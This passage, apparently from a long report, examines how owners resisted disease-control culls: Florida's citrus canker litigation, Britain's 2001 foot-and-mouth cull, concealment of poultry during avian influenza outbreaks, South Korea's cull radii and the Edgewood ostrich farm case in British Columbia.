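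The court ruled for the state on 12 February 2004. All six justices who took part agreed on the result, though two would have adopted the lower court's opinion. The outcome depended largely on how strictly the court should review the law. The owners relied on *Corneal v. State Plant Board*, a 1957 case in which the same court had allowed the state to destroy property without payment only within "the narrowest limits of actual necessity". Under that test, the state would have had to defend the 1,900 feet in detail. The Department argued for a much easier test, under which a law needs only a reasonable relationship to a legitimate aim.

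In *Haire v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, Pariente (2004) chose the test that was easier for the state to meet, because the state had promised to pay for the trees. The owners called the payments a token, but she read the fixed sums as a minimum that courts could raise. Under the easier test, the trial judge's doubts about Gottwald's study hardly mattered, because legislators had a published study, had heard arguments on both sides of it, and were entitled to make up their own minds. The owners conceded at the hearing that they could not win on the radius under this test, so the ruling leaves open whether 1,900 feet was the right distance.

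A stricter test might not have saved the trees. Kamprath notes that the appeal court said it would have upheld the law even under such a test, because the owners had offered no other way to eradicate canker. The spraying they proposed in 2000 was a way to manage the disease without eradicating it.

The owners also argued that due process required the state to give them a hearing before it cut down their trees. The court had required one in 1959 for trees threatened by the burrowing nematode, a root-feeding worm that spreads about 36 feet a year. Canker can travel much farther in a single storm, so Pariente held that the state could cut trees without a prior hearing. Owners could still use the ten-day window to ask an appeal court whether their tree stood within 1,900 feet of an infected one. She considered that sufficient because distance was the only relevant question under the law.

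The court allowed the Department to cover many properties in one search-warrant application, provided that it described each property and showed probable cause for searching it. The court also accepted electronic signatures. The state had not appealed against the ruling on county-wide warrants, so the owners' win on that point stood. Pariente acknowledged the anger over the programme and told the owners that the decision was "not a judgment on the sentimental or economic value" of their trees. The court refused a rehearing in April.

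### At the gate

Some owners resisted in person. According to Kamprath, Alexander Christopher, of Delray Shores in Palm Beach County, was arrested in 2001 after he interfered with workers preparing to cut down his trees. Officers used pepper spray on other owners who blocked the crews.

The Department usually began by sending information officers door to door to ask for permission, and sought warrants when that failed. A 2004 trade press report, Lawn & Landscape's *Florida seeks ok to enforce canker law*, quotes a Department spokesman who put recent refusals at only 6.7 percent of the owners asked. At the time, the Department was applying for warrants for 500 Miami-Dade properties whose owners it had repeatedly failed to reach. An injunction obstructed the cull far more than refusals on this scale, because it also protected the trees of neighbours who would have let the crew in.

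Even owners who never went to court could benefit from a conflict between two deadlines. An ordinary Florida search warrant lasted ten days, the same time an owner had to contest the removal order. The Florida Senate's *Senate Staff Analysis and Economic Impact Statement* (2004) explains that warrants expired while the Department waited, so it had to apply several times for a single property. The Department had earlier obtained 60-day warrants, until opponents of the programme persuaded the issuing judge that the law did not permit them.

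The legislature removed this obstacle in *Senate Bill No. 2484* (2004), which created an "agriculture warrant" and gave the state back much of what it had lost with the county-wide warrant. The new warrant lasted 60 days, Department employees could carry it out without a police officer, and an owner who wilfully refused entry committed a misdemeanour. The Department still had to describe each property, but it could establish probable cause by showing that the property lay inside a quarantine area.

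### How long the interruptions lasted

| Period | What blocked or limited cutting | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| March 1998 to January 2000 at the latest | Moratorium on cutting healthy trees | The state adopted the 1,900-foot policy |
| November 2000 to mid-2001 | Broward injunction protecting healthy trees | Appeal court sent the plaintiffs to an administrative judge |
| 2001, until 20 July | Two Miami-Dade injunctions over searches without warrants | Appeal court found that the county and city had no standing |
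| August 2001 to spring 2002 | Administrative ruling that the rules were too vague | The legislature wrote the radius into law |
| May 2002 to January 2003 or later | Broward order against the 2002 law, and strict conditions on warrants | Appeal court reversed most of it, and the Supreme Court agreed in February 2004 |
| Until the 2004 warrant law | Ten-day limit on search warrants | The legislature created a 60-day warrant |

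Adams and colleagues count two 18-month gaps between 2000 and 2004 when court orders kept the state from cutting healthy residential trees. The first fits the time from the November 2000 injunction to the 2002 law, if it includes the months after the administrative ruling. The second must have continued after the state won its appeal in January 2003, because the order overturned on appeal was only eight months old. With the 1998 moratorium, which lasted 12 to 22 months, the halts total 48 to 58 months, or roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the six years before the *Haire* decision. The courts may not have caused the 1998 moratorium, however.

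The University of Florida's *New UF/IFAS study says benefits of state citrus canker eradication program outweigh costs* (2005) estimated that crews could have removed every infected and exposed tree by the end of 2005, but that the legal halts in Miami-Dade and Broward would extend the work until January 2008. The state had won the main constitutional case, but it still had about 170,000 trees to cut down in South Florida.

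## Refusing entry: Britain's foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

British farmers who opposed the foot-and-mouth cull of 2001 mostly defended one farm at a time, against a ministry that wanted to kill their animals within two days. They never won an injunction like the one in Broward, which had protected the trees of Floridians who had not gone to court. Several hundred appeals succeeded, but Britain still eradicated the disease in just over seven months.

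Britain eradicated the disease by slaughtering more than six million animals, at a cost to the public of over £3 billion by the National Audit Office's estimate. Private businesses, chiefly in tourism, lost over £5 billion. In mid-April, more than 10,000 vets, soldiers and other staff were killing up to 100,000 animals a day.

### Three kinds of slaughter

Popular accounts often run together three operations that had different purposes.

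| Operation | Animals killed | Timing in 2001 | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-kilometre cull | Mainly sheep within three kilometres of an infected farm, in north Cumbria and southwest Scotland | Approved 15 March, carried out from 22 March to mid-May | Plan for 700,000 sheep on 2,000 premises |
| Contiguous cull | All susceptible livestock on farms neighbouring an infected one | Decided 23 March, in force from 27 March, eased for cattle on 26 April | About 1.2 million animals |
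| Welfare slaughter | Animals stranded by the movement bans | While the bans lasted | More than two million animals |

Officials ordered the sheep cull because infected sheep had mixed with thousands of others at Longtown market in Cumbria in February. The disease is hard to see in sheep, so officials assumed that flocks near known cases might have it. The contiguous cull was based on the modellers' estimate that a farm within 1.5 kilometres of an infected one had a 17 percent chance of becoming infected later.

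Even specialists have confused the contiguous cull with the three-kilometre cull. *The Power to Panic* (Campbell and Lee, 2003), a fierce legal critique, describes the contiguous cull as typically killing every animal within three kilometres of a suspected case. The three-kilometre cull applied to only two regions and spared cattle.

### Locked gates and second opinions

Most farmers let the slaughter teams in. Lord Monro of Langholm, who farmed in the Scottish Borders, said in a debate recorded in Hansard that a ministry vet telephoned on Easter Saturday and all his sheep were dead by the end of Easter Sunday. He said it happened too quickly for anyone to protest, and that his neighbours would not have protested anyway because they believed the cull would help to stop the disease. The National Farmers' Union also accepted that both culls were necessary.

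A farmer who disagreed could refuse access, and even a short delay mattered because the target was 48 hours. The ministry then sometimes had to ask the High Court for an injunction, whereas in Florida it was the owners who sought injunctions, to keep the crews out. Lord Whitty, a junior minister, later told the Lords that the government had lacked adequate powers of entry for a contiguous cull.

More often, farmers asked the ministry to reconsider. According to a written answer in Hansard (2002), there were 584 appeals, 534 of them against contiguous culls, and local vets dealt with all but four. Owners won 336 of the contiguous cases, or 63 percent. The vets could look at the farm, unlike the judges who heard Florida homeowners' appeals. Officials spared some farms because only an outlying part touched the infected premises and the livestock were kept elsewhere.

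Resistance was strongest in Devon, where about a fifth of the affected farmers asked for a review. According to the National Audit Office, the fiercest opponents were owners of prime cattle and "hobby farmers", who kept a few animals alongside another income. Of the groups in Britain, the hobby farmers most resembled Florida's bystanders, since a closed export market cost them little. The ministry also weakened its own case by falling behind on disposal. The backlog of dead animals in Devon passed 100,000, and Farmers Weekly's correspondent there reported that farmers could not see the point of killing healthy stock while infected carcasses lay rotting for up to a week. On 24 April the official in charge of operations at Exeter warned London that people increasingly thought the policy could not be applied.

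Across the country, officials never slaughtered the animals on a seventh of the farms they had designated as contiguous. After the 48-hour target came into force, they met it on 45 percent of the contiguous farms with usable records and took more than 72 hours on 37 percent. Researchers at Imperial College calculated that if officials had met the slaughter targets in full from 1 April, 16 percent fewer farms would have been infected and 30 percent fewer would have lost their animals. Resistance can account for only part of the missed and late culls, because officials also struggled to find out who owned neighbouring fields and for weeks had too few vets.

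### Phoenix the calf

In April a slaughter team killed 15 cattle and 30 sheep belonging to Philip and Michaela Board, whose farm at Membury in Devon lay near an infected one. A white calf less than two weeks old survived and spent five days beside her dead mother before anyone found her. The Boards named her Phoenix and refused to let officials come back to kill her. According to The Independent, Michaela Board called reporters and told the ministry to get an injunction.

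Phoenix the calf was on the front pages on 25 April, and protest calls flooded the prime minister's office. Downing Street then announced that she would live, as NZ Herald's *Phoenix the calf spared from foot-and-mouth cull* reported. From 26 April local vets could spare cattle on farms next to infected ones if the animals showed no signs of disease and the farm had good precautions against infection. They could also spare some rare breeds of sheep, but the cull still applied to other sheep and to pigs. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cute Calf Helps Limit Livestock Slaughter*, an opposition politician attributed the change to the newspaper pictures, while the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, denied that the policy had been relaxed.

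There were reasons for the announcement besides Phoenix. The ministry now had enough vets to keep neighbouring herds under observation, and cattle show the disease much more clearly than sheep do. The warning from Exeter had also arrived two days earlier. Phoenix probably affected the timing of the announcement more than its content.

The epidemic was also well past its worst. Confirmed cases had peaked on 30 March, and by mid-April the daily average had fallen from 27 to 16 in a week. By the time the government spared the calf, officials had confirmed 1,479 of the eventual 2,026 cases, or 73 percent. The government was giving up part of a measure it needed less than it had a month before.

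Critics cited the early peak in infections as evidence against the contiguous cull. The ministry's own epidemiologists gave them some support, estimating that infections peaked 11 days before confirmed cases did. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, replied that the cull changed the record of infections from before it began. If a team killed a herd that was incubating the disease, nobody counted that herd as a case, so an infection from several days earlier was missing from the curve. This could move the apparent peak by a few days, but the estimates are too rough to show whether that was enough to explain the early peak.

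### Farmers and the ministry in court

The earliest challenge to the policy as a whole came from Peter and Juliet Kindersley, organic farmers in Berkshire who had made their money in publishing. In March they applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether the government has acted within its powers. According to Wright (2001), in *High Court challenge*, they doubted that the ministry had the power to kill animals as a precaution, and said the disease was already spreading faster than the slaughter teams could work. They wanted vaccination instead.

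*Green light for cull court challenge* (Driver, 2001) reports that on 29 March a judge ruled that Peter Kindersley had "an arguable case" and set a full hearing for the following Monday. Kindersley's website was urging farmers without infected animals to keep officials off their land. He withdrew the challenge on the day of the hearing, and his spokeswoman said in Farmers Weekly's *High Court challenge abandoned* (2001) that they had not wanted to stop the cull, which she called "an essential part of controlling the disease". The contiguous cull was less than a week old, and British opponents never again came so close to halting it nationwide.

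The later cases mostly concerned single farms. On 25 April a Scottish judge, Lord Carloway, ruled against Peter Buckley of Westerhall Farm in Dumfriesshire, whose sheep fell within the three-kilometre cull. A boggy hill 400 metres high separated the sheep from the infected farm, and the wind had been blowing the other way. But the judge accepted that ministers had grounds to believe infection could have reached the flock. He also thought the policy was flexible enough to be lawful, because Buckley had been able to argue for an exception.

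On 22 May the ministry obtained an injunction against a farmer named Winslade. His barrister had only a few hours to prepare, and the judge did not see Alex Donaldson's recent papers on airborne spread. Those papers were in evidence a month later, when the ministry sought another injunction so that it could kill a pig called Grunty and Rosemary Upton's pet sheep in Somerset. Mr Justice Harrison refused it on 21 June. Upton's supporters believed that Donaldson's evidence had decided the case. Her solicitors said the ministry would now have to assess the risk on each contiguous farm separately.

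In December the government told Parliament that officials had sought High Court injunctions four times, winning two and losing two (Hansard, 2001). In another 31 cases the owners had dropped their challenge before a hearing. Owners had also made three claims for judicial review, of which they had withdrawn one and lost another, while the third was still going on. The ministry's headquarters knew of 14,379 animals that officials had killed after owners lost or withdrew their challenges, about 0.3 percent of all the animals killed for disease control.

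Critics give different figures: Campbell and Lee say the ministry usually withdrew, from 11 of 14 cases it had brought and from at least 200 other proceedings. A solicitor quoted in the Lords said it had backed out of seven of his nine cases. The two sides may have been counting different things, since either party could seem to have withdrawn when a dispute ended before a hearing. But if the critics are even roughly right, the official court record leaves out most of what farmers gained by threatening to go to court.

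Taking a case through to a hearing was financially risky. Janet Hughes, a teacher who challenged the slaughter policy in August, lost after a four-hour hearing and faced costs of about £25,000. Donations covered only £5,000 of this, according to *Court cull woman to fight on* (Davies, 2001).

Some of the farms that resisted had the disease. Campbell and Lee assert that, on the best information available, none of them did, and another solicitor reported that no animals belonging to her 200 farming clients had fallen ill. But according to the government's December answer, seven of 34 premises whose owners had appealed, about a fifth, later tested positive. These premises were not a random sample, and some may have caught the disease while the argument went on. One of the two farms where a court had refused an injunction also tested positive, according to a companion answer in Hansard (2001).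 Laboratory results exist for only about 5 percent of contiguous farms, and 30 percent of those tested were positive. This probably overstates the true rate because vets tended to sample where animals looked ill.

### Whether the cull was legal

The Animal Health Act 1981 let the minister slaughter animals that had foot-and-mouth disease, were suspected of having it or had been in contact with it. It also covered animals that appeared to the minister to have been "in any way exposed to the infection". The government relied on this last clause for the contiguous cull.

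Lord Willoughby de Broke opened the Lords debate on the question in June 2002. He objected that the clause covered animals that had already been exposed, whereas the cull killed animals that might be exposed later. He cited Donaldson's work to argue that most of the animals killed could not have met the test. Lord Whitty answered that Donaldson had studied only airborne spread, while most local infection travelled with animals, people and vehicles. He said that the Act left the judgement to the minister, provided it was reasonable, and that vets and epidemiologists had advised that farms close to a case were at the highest risk. He added that the European Commission had known of and approved the policy.

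They also disagreed about what the courts had decided. In Hansard (2002), Whitty said that judges had upheld the contiguous cull both times it came before them. He dismissed the Upton ruling as irrelevant because Upton's animals were suspected of direct contact with infection, and said that the judge in that case had called the contiguous cull reasonable. Yet a government answer two months later listed three contiguous cull cases that had reached court, including one won by a farmer whose farm later became infected. A judge could accept the policy and still find too little risk on a particular farm, so the farmer's win does not show that the policy was unlawful.

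Critics were most encouraged when the government then asked Parliament for a wider power to slaughter. The ministry's consultation paper said that this would allow culling "in a wider range of circumstances than is at present possible". Campbell and Lee treat the sentence as an admission that the existing power was insufficient. It is awkward for the government, but officials who had spent months arguing with solicitors had good reason to want clearer wording even if the old wording was sufficient. The Duke of Montrose, a farmer who spoke in the same debate, argued that the cull as a whole was not illegal, but that a farmer who questioned it was entitled to have the case considered on its own merits. His position fits the rulings better than that of either the government or its critics.

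### Why the resistance did not prevent eradication

Exempting one farm didn't stop the slaughter teams from going to the next. The reviews let the ministry exempt the farms its own vets thought least dangerous, and a campaign can succeed despite scattered exemptions of that kind. Farmers generally wanted the disease gone, and the state paid them for the animals it killed.

Officials brought the disease under control sooner where they carried out the culls more fully. According to the National Audit Office, this helped to confine the outbreak quickly in Dumfries and Galloway. But *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (Anderson, 2002), the report of the government's main inquiry, also credits Scotland with better planning and closer relations between officials and farmers, so the comparison with Devon does not isolate the effect of resistance.

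The epidemic lasted another five months after the rules for cattle changed. Its worst late flare-up, around Settle in North Yorkshire, infected 55 premises between May and July. The virus had arrived on a haulier's truck in February and circulated unnoticed among sheep until cattle caught it. People, vehicles and livestock moved under licence then carried it from farm to farm. The National Audit Office does not connect the flare-up with refusals to allow culling.

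It does attribute some of the local spread to quieter forms of disobedience. By the end of July local authorities knew of at least 730 illegal movements of animals. Near Thirsk, also in North Yorkshire, early checks found that 77 of 569 vehicles had not been properly disinfected. The authorities put 900 square miles there under special restrictions, licensed every vehicle that visited a farm and patrolled the lanes day and night. By mid-September the failure rate had dropped to around 5 percent, and the last case came at the end of that month. Farmers who secretly moved a few sheep may have done more to spread the virus than those who refused entry and called a solicitor, because officials knew where the animals of those who refused were.

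### What changed afterwards

Iain Anderson, who led the inquiry, took 576 written submissions and held public meetings in the worst-hit regions. He concluded that the culls of apparently healthy animals had become very unpopular "despite their contribution to disease control". He criticised the government for introducing them at short notice and often explaining them poorly. Trust had begun to fail before these culls started. On 11 March, with 164 cases confirmed and the disease spreading fast, Nick Brown had said on television that he was "absolutely certain" it was under control. Anderson thought any future campaign would depend on farmers' cooperation, and that the ministry should start by admitting its mistakes.

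Parliament gave ministers more power to act without that cooperation. The Animal Health Act 2002 lets them slaughter any animals they think should be killed to prevent the spread of foot-and-mouth disease, whether or not the animals have been exposed. This removed the argument farmers had relied on in 2001. The Act also strengthened powers of entry and, in Campbell and Lee's view, left owners little chance to argue their case before the slaughter. In return, it required ministers to prepare a national contingency plan and to publish how they would decide on preventive culls and how an owner could have a decision reviewed.

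The plans later moved away from automatically culling livestock on neighbouring farms. By the time of the National Audit Office's progress report *Foot and Mouth Disease* (2005), officials intended to kill livestock on infected farms and animals known to have been exposed, but to spare neighbouring farms unless vets found a way infection could have reached them. Emergency vaccination had also become an option. The ministry could have 50 vaccination teams in the field within five days and held enough material for more than 20 million doses. A rehearsal in June 2004 ended with a decision to vaccinate.

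In 2001 the government drew up plans to vaccinate up to 180,000 cattle but never used them, largely because the farmers' unions and parts of the food industry opposed them. Organised farmers thus blocked the main alternative to the mass slaughter that individual farmers were failing to stop. After 2001 the ministry spent years discussing vaccination with producers and retailers so that it would not have to win them over during an epidemic.

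The 2005 plans still allowed a wider cull of neighbouring farms if the first measures failed and vaccination was not feasible. When foot-and-mouth disease returned in 2007, it reached only eight premises in Surrey and Berkshire, according to the UK Government's response to a second Anderson review. That outbreak was too small to show whether farmers would accept another large cull.

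## Hiding birds and contesting orders: culls against avian influenza

Officials fighting avian influenza often do not know which flocks they need to cull, whereas in Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth cull they knew which farmers had locked them out. A household that expects to lose its chickens can leave the first deaths unreported, move the other birds to a relative's yard or sell them at the next market. Some owners of larger flocks have refused openly or gone to court. One ostrich farm in Canada failed to report its dead birds and then fought the cull order for ten months.

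### What hiding does to an outbreak

An owner who reports a few dead birds usually loses the rest of the flock to a cull. If the owner waits, the deaths may stop, or the cause may turn out to be Newcastle disease, a common viral disease of poultry with similar signs. Selling the surviving birds recovers part of their value, but it can also carry the virus to a market where birds from many villages mix. Until someone reports the deaths, the authorities don't know to restrict movements or check the neighbours' flocks.

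Delay alone can be enough to keep an outbreak going. In an invented example, an infected flock infects one other every five days until a crew kills it. If the owner reports promptly and the crew comes on the fourth day, the flock infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. A hidden flock spreads the virus for ten days and infects two others. If a share h of owners hide their birds, then

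R = 0.8 × (1 − h) + 2 × h

and R reaches one when h is one-sixth. Officials could have the cooperation of 80 percent of owners and still lose control.

In 2017 a farm on the South Korean island of Jeju bought five chickens that died two days later. The farm reported nothing until three more died, four days after the first deaths. The government then banned live poultry sales nationwide, according to The Poultry Site's *Govt Bans Live Poultry Sales After Bird Flu Cases* (2017).

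Many people who handle poultry say they would not report a possible outbreak. *Knowledge and Perceptions of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) among Poultry Traders* describes interviews with 413 traders at 17 live bird markets on the Indonesian islands of Bali and Lombok in 2008 and 2009. Two-thirds were unwilling to report sudden or suspicious poultry deaths, although more than half knew that infected birds could pass on the virus. In a survey in Nigeria's Kwara State, cited in *Deficient Reporting in Avian Influenza Surveillance, Mali*, 56.5 percent of respondents said they would not notify officials if they suspected bird flu in their flocks.

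Some owners who don't report dead birds aren't resisting a cull. A Cambodian owner quoted in *Role of regulatory capacity in the animal and human health systems* had never heard of H5N1, the type of bird flu virus behind most recent outbreaks. Almost every household in the village lost chickens in the same season each year, and nobody told the vet. In Mali, owners often did not know whom to tell or thought that nothing could be done, while others distrusted the government and its payments. Surveys that count unreported deaths therefore overstate how many owners are hiding birds from a cull. Failing to report has the same effect on the virus whatever the reason, but a telephone number is enough only for owners who don't know whom to call, because frightened owners need a reason to report.

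### Household flocks in Egypt, Indonesia and Vietnam

Between five and seven million rural Egyptian households keep poultry, according to *Predicting risk of avian influenza a(H5N1) in Egypt*. A mixed flock of 73 birds earns about $397 a year, nearly three times the state pension for a widowed person. After H5N1 appeared in February 2006, the authorities killed about 40 million birds in two years, on commercial farms and in household yards.

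Owners responded by keeping quiet about the disease. *Experiences in Participatory Surveillance and Community-based Reporting Systems* (Mariner, Jones et al., 2014) describes how the first culls frightened owners and how officials then mismanaged the payments. When the authorities went on culling without paying, official reports of the disease fell dramatically. In 2007 and 2008, officials discovered most poultry outbreaks while investigating confirmed or suspected human cases. Some local authorities also feared that finding outbreaks would make their veterinary services look bad, which gave them a reason to keep quiet too.

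Vergne, Grosbois and colleagues (2012), in *Avian Influenza Vaccination of Poultry and Passive Case Reporting, Egypt*, estimated how many infected districts the authorities were missing. They used capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed for counting wild animals. If two independent lists of infected districts have few names in common, both must be missing many. They compared four lists: farmers' reports, official testing, the findings of teams that questioned villagers, and human cases. Between December 2008 and June 2009, farmers' reports revealed about 25 percent of the infected districts. A year later they revealed 59 percent, although the virus was in roughly as many districts. The raw counts changed similarly, with farmers reporting the disease in only five of the 28 districts where a person fell ill in the first period and in 11 of 17 in the second.

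Fear of culling does not easily explain the improvement in reporting, because the policy of culling without payment had not changed. Egypt had, however, stopped vaccinating household flocks in July 2009, between the two periods, after starting to vaccinate poultry in March 2006. Vergne and colleagues suspect that owners had trusted the vaccine too much and failed to recognise the disease in vaccinated birds. The teams that questioned villagers had also been working for a year by the second period and may have encouraged some owners to report. Concealment was a serious problem in Egypt, but the low reporting rate of 2009 is not a reliable measure of it.

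Indonesia had more than 300 million backyard birds and over 400 district veterinary services that answered to local governments. *Avian influenza (H5N1) virus, epidemiology and its effects on backyard poultry* reports that a later investigation put the first outbreaks in August 2003, about five months before the first official report. In 2004 the government turned to vaccination and limited culling mainly to infected flocks and those in direct contact with them. Nobody knew how far the virus had spread until 2006, when teams of vets and other animal health workers began asking villagers about sudden bird deaths and testing suspect birds on the spot. Within three months they had found multiple outbreaks in 11 of the first 12 districts they searched. By 2009 laboratory or field tests had confirmed the virus in 31 of 33 provinces.

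The searches show that concealment was only one of Indonesia's difficulties. Once the teams found the outbreaks, the district services could not deal with them all. The services had little money, and unpaid owners were reluctant to let them kill birds. If every owner had reported every death from the start, the services would have been overwhelmed sooner.

As the teams won villagers' trust, owners made more voluntary reports, which eventually led to more confirmed outbreaks than the teams' own searches. Officials responded to a report within a day and a half on average. The large poultry companies remained distrustful, so the teams worked mainly with backyard owners. Mariner and colleagues conclude that control strategies relying heavily on culling, quarantine or market closures often leave the authorities with poor information. They helped run the programmes they describe, but the Egyptian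 test results support their conclusion. Testing 24,253 birds before slaughter found eight infections, whereas the teams that questioned villagers found 57 in 88 samples from suspected cases.

Vietnam began by culling more than 40 million birds in the epidemic of 2003 and 2004, but the virus came back. In late 2005 the government started a national vaccination campaign, and it later confined most culling to infected flocks. Of the three Mekong countries in *Role of regulatory capacity*, only Vietnam had a formal policy of paying owners for culled birds, which gave them more reason to report outbreaks than owners in Cambodia and Laos had.

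All three countries moved away from mass culling, and the virus stayed in all three. Their experience comes closer than Britain's to supporting the claim that resistance forces governments to live with a disease. But the effect of owners' silence is hard to separate from the effects of the number of flocks, weak local services and the cost of replacing so many birds. The last two alone would probably have made Indonesia's programme fail.

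### Why killing every chicken worked in Hong Kong

In 1997 Hong Kong had the first known human outbreak of H5N1, which infected 18 people and killed six. At the end of December the government ordered the slaughter of all the territory's chickens and the other poultry kept with them, about 1.5 million birds in total. It also stopped imports from mainland China. The human outbreak ended after these measures.

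Most of Hong Kong's poultry was on commercial farms and in markets that officials already inspected. They could visit every one within days, before many owners had time to hide or sell their birds, and once the markets closed there was nowhere to sell them. Officials in Egypt could not reach millions of household flocks that quickly. Hong Kong's government could also control the main route by which new birds arrived, but H5N1 returned to the city's poultry in 2001 and 2002, and the authorities had to cull again.

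### South Korea's three-kilometre circles

South Korea has large commercial farms, a well-organised veterinary service and outbreaks that usually begin when migratory birds arrive. During the epidemic of 2016 and 2017, the government extended its standard cull radius from 500 metres to three kilometres, which covers 36 times the area, and crews killed 37.8 million birds on 946 farms. Han, An and Ji (2021), in *Analyzing Spatial Dependency of the 2016–2017 Korean HPAI Outbreak*, count 401 infected farms among those they analysed, so more than half of the 946 farms probably lost flocks with no confirmed infection. The government spent about 300 billion won, or $270 million, on quarantine and payments to owners.

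Researchers have not agreed on whether three kilometres was a sensible cull radius. Han and colleagues calculated each farm's risk of infection and found that farms with similar risks clustered at distances of up to 2.2 kilometres, and again between 2.7 and 3 kilometres, which they treat as effective cull radii. However, neighbouring farms may have similar risks because they lie near the same wetland, and killing one flock does not protect another from wild ducks. The same analysis found that farms closer to migratory bird habitats were more likely to become infected.

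*Elucidating the Local Transmission Dynamics of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N6* used a more direct method, comparing virus samples from 311 infected farms to group those with related infections. It found that culling within three kilometres of an infected farm might be effective where duck farms were dense, but that it did not appear to reduce local spread much around chicken farms. So an egg farmer two kilometres from an outbreak had better grounds for objecting than a duck farmer at the same distance.

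The virus returned in the winter of 2020. By mid-February 2021 South Korea had confirmed about 100 outbreaks on farms and killed some 26 million birds, and opposition was growing. According to PoultryMed's *S. Korea to temporarily ease AI-related culling rules* (2021), farmers complained that the culls were raising prices, which benefited importers. North Gyeongsang Province asked the agriculture ministry to spare a farm within three kilometres of an infected farm in Pohang because the two had no known link, according to Park's *Pohang City Layer Farm Confirmed with Highly Pathogenic AI... 285,000 Birds Culled*.

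The best-known refusal came from Sanan Village, a communal egg farm in Hwaseong with about 37,000 hens. In December 2020, an outbreak less than two kilometres away put its apparently healthy flock inside the culling zone. The farm refused the cull for about two months while unsold eggs piled up.

On 15 February the government cut the radius to one kilometre, which reduced the area by eight-ninths, and limited the extra culling to the kind of poultry kept on the infected farm. Protesters in central Seoul that day demanded vaccination and an end to pre-emptive culls. But Moon, in *AI Domestic Confirmed Cases Surpass 100... Reducing Culling and Reforming Testing System*, attributes the change to egg prices, which had risen by about 28 percent since the start of the year. The spread of the virus had also slowed. The agriculture minister, Kim Hyun-soo, still defended the wider circle in parliament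 the next day, saying that outbreaks were hard to manage once the virus began to spread. Sanan Village still lost its hens later that month under the original order.

According to WATTAgNet's *South Korea amends avian flu culling rules*, the shorter radius was to last only two weeks. The government later scaled back culling further by exempting farms that strictly followed its hygiene rules, which gave owners a reason to cooperate before an outbreak. In recent cases local officials have gone back to 500 metres. Asia Economy's *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Detected at Native Chicken Farm in Eumbong-meyon, Asan* describes an outbreak in April 2025 with 13 farms inside the three-kilometre radius. The city culled pre-emptively at the two within 500 metres and restricted movements at the others.

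South Korea reduced the pre-emptive part of the cull while still trying to clear the virus from its farms. It had 62 farm outbreaks in the 2025–26 season, according to Avian Flu Diary's *South Korea APQA Issues HPAI Alert* (2026), fewer than in either of the two epidemics when it used the three-kilometre circle. This makes it hard to argue that the wider circle was necessary, though it doesn't show that the smaller one works equally well, because the viruses and the number of infected wild birds differ from year to year.

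### The ostriches at Edgewood

Universal Ostrich Farms kept nearly 400 ostriches in Edgewood, British Columbia. In late 2024 several hundred wild ducks landed on an open pond at the farm, and in December ostriches began to die. The outbreak killed nearly 70 within a few weeks. The owners did not notify the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which learned of the deaths from an anonymous tip, according to an opinion article in Policy Options by Joshua Langston, Shawn Harmon and Janice Graham. On 31 December, after tests confirmed H5N1, the agency ordered the owners to dispose of the flock.

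They asked for an exemption, saying that the surviving birds were healthy and had become immune, that their genes were rare and that scientists could learn from them. The agency rejected the request for lack of evidence. Its stamping-out policy made no exception for birds that seemed well.

The owners' argument about immunity had some basis. Animals that recover from an infection often have some protection, and by autumn the remaining ostriches had lived for months without another reported wave of deaths. But some might never have caught the virus, and others might still have carried it. Langston and his co-authors, who strongly criticize the farm, add that ostriches can spread bird flu without appearing sick and that the virus from Edgewood was unusually dangerous to mice. They also cite evidence before the Federal Court that wild animals had entered the quarantine area and scavenged carcasses.

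The agency also had reason to refuse an exception because owners who could save a flock by keeping it alive long enough would have a strong motive to delay reporting and then go to court. But a rule that requires killing every survivor also gives owners a motive not to report. Exempting only flocks whose owners had reported promptly would avoid rewarding delay, though it would not have helped this farm.

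In May 2025 the Federal Court found that the agency had acted reasonably and followed a fair procedure. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed on 21 August. It accepted the farm's argument that courts should review the policy behind such an order for reasonableness, as they do the order itself, but this did not change the result. The judges had to decide whether the agency's choice was reasonable, not whether killing the birds was the best option.

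By then the farm had powerful supporters abroad. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, wrote to the agency in May with the heads of two federal health bodies, asking it to consider sparing the flock for research. In July he asked for a delay. CBS News' *Canadian ostrich farm loses long legal battle to avoid cull* (2025) reported that Mehmet Oz, who ran the US government's main public health insurance programmes, offered to take the birds at his ranch in Florida but was turned down. Protesters camped on the farm. Some had taken part in the Canadian movement against COVID-19 restrictions, and the dispute led to vandalism and an alleged assault, according to Global News' *The B.C. ostrich cull controversy, explained*.

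On 24 September a Supreme Court of Canada judge suspended the cull. Administrative Law Matters' *Staying the Ostrich Cull* points out that her order only kept the birds alive until the court could consider the farm's application, though some news reports treated it as a breakthrough. She had not assessed the application's chances, and she left the flock in the agency's custody. A Court of Appeal judge had already refused a longer suspension, partly because the Supreme Court seemed unlikely to take the case.

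The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the farm's appeal on 6 November 2025. About 330 birds were still to be killed, according to Cassels' *SCC Gives Green Light for Cull of Ostriches at BC Ostrich Farm* (2025). Marksmen began shooting the ostriches that night, and people watching a live video from the farm heard the gunfire.

The owners had delayed the cull by just over ten months. The authorities had to guard the flock, police the protests and close the airspace above the farm. It is less clear whether the delay also harmed other farmers. In its statement on the day of the ruling, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency cited risks to human and animal health and to poultry exports worth C$1.75 billion a year, but it named no farm that the ostriches had infected. Bird flu had affected more than 11 million birds in British Columbia by October 2025, so one remote farm could have accounted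 for only a small part of the province's outbreak. The agency was also defending a rule that it needed other owners to follow.

No court found the rule unreasonable, and the agency carried out the order as written. The owners are now seeking damages in a lawsuit filed on 30 October 2026. They claim that the agency unlawfully seized 1,200 eggs and destroyed a planned dietary supplement business with projected revenue of C$200 million, according to The Canadian Press' *Ostrich farm sues for loss of dietary pill business* (2026). They also say that the agency offered payment for only 314 of 351 birds. At the maximum of about US$2,200 a bird, that offer would be less than US$700,000. No court has tested the new claims.

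### Hidden flocks, wild birds and vaccination

Hiding infected birds can keep the virus going in poultry, but it cannot explain why the virus keeps reaching countries that have cleared it. The ducks at Edgewood arrived before there was any cull to resist. In South Korea, the H5N9 subtype first appeared in the 2025–26 season, when it caused five of the 62 farm outbreaks. The following autumn it caused at least three of the first seven. Because the subtype was new to the country, it more likely came from wild birds than from flocks that farmers had been hiding for years.

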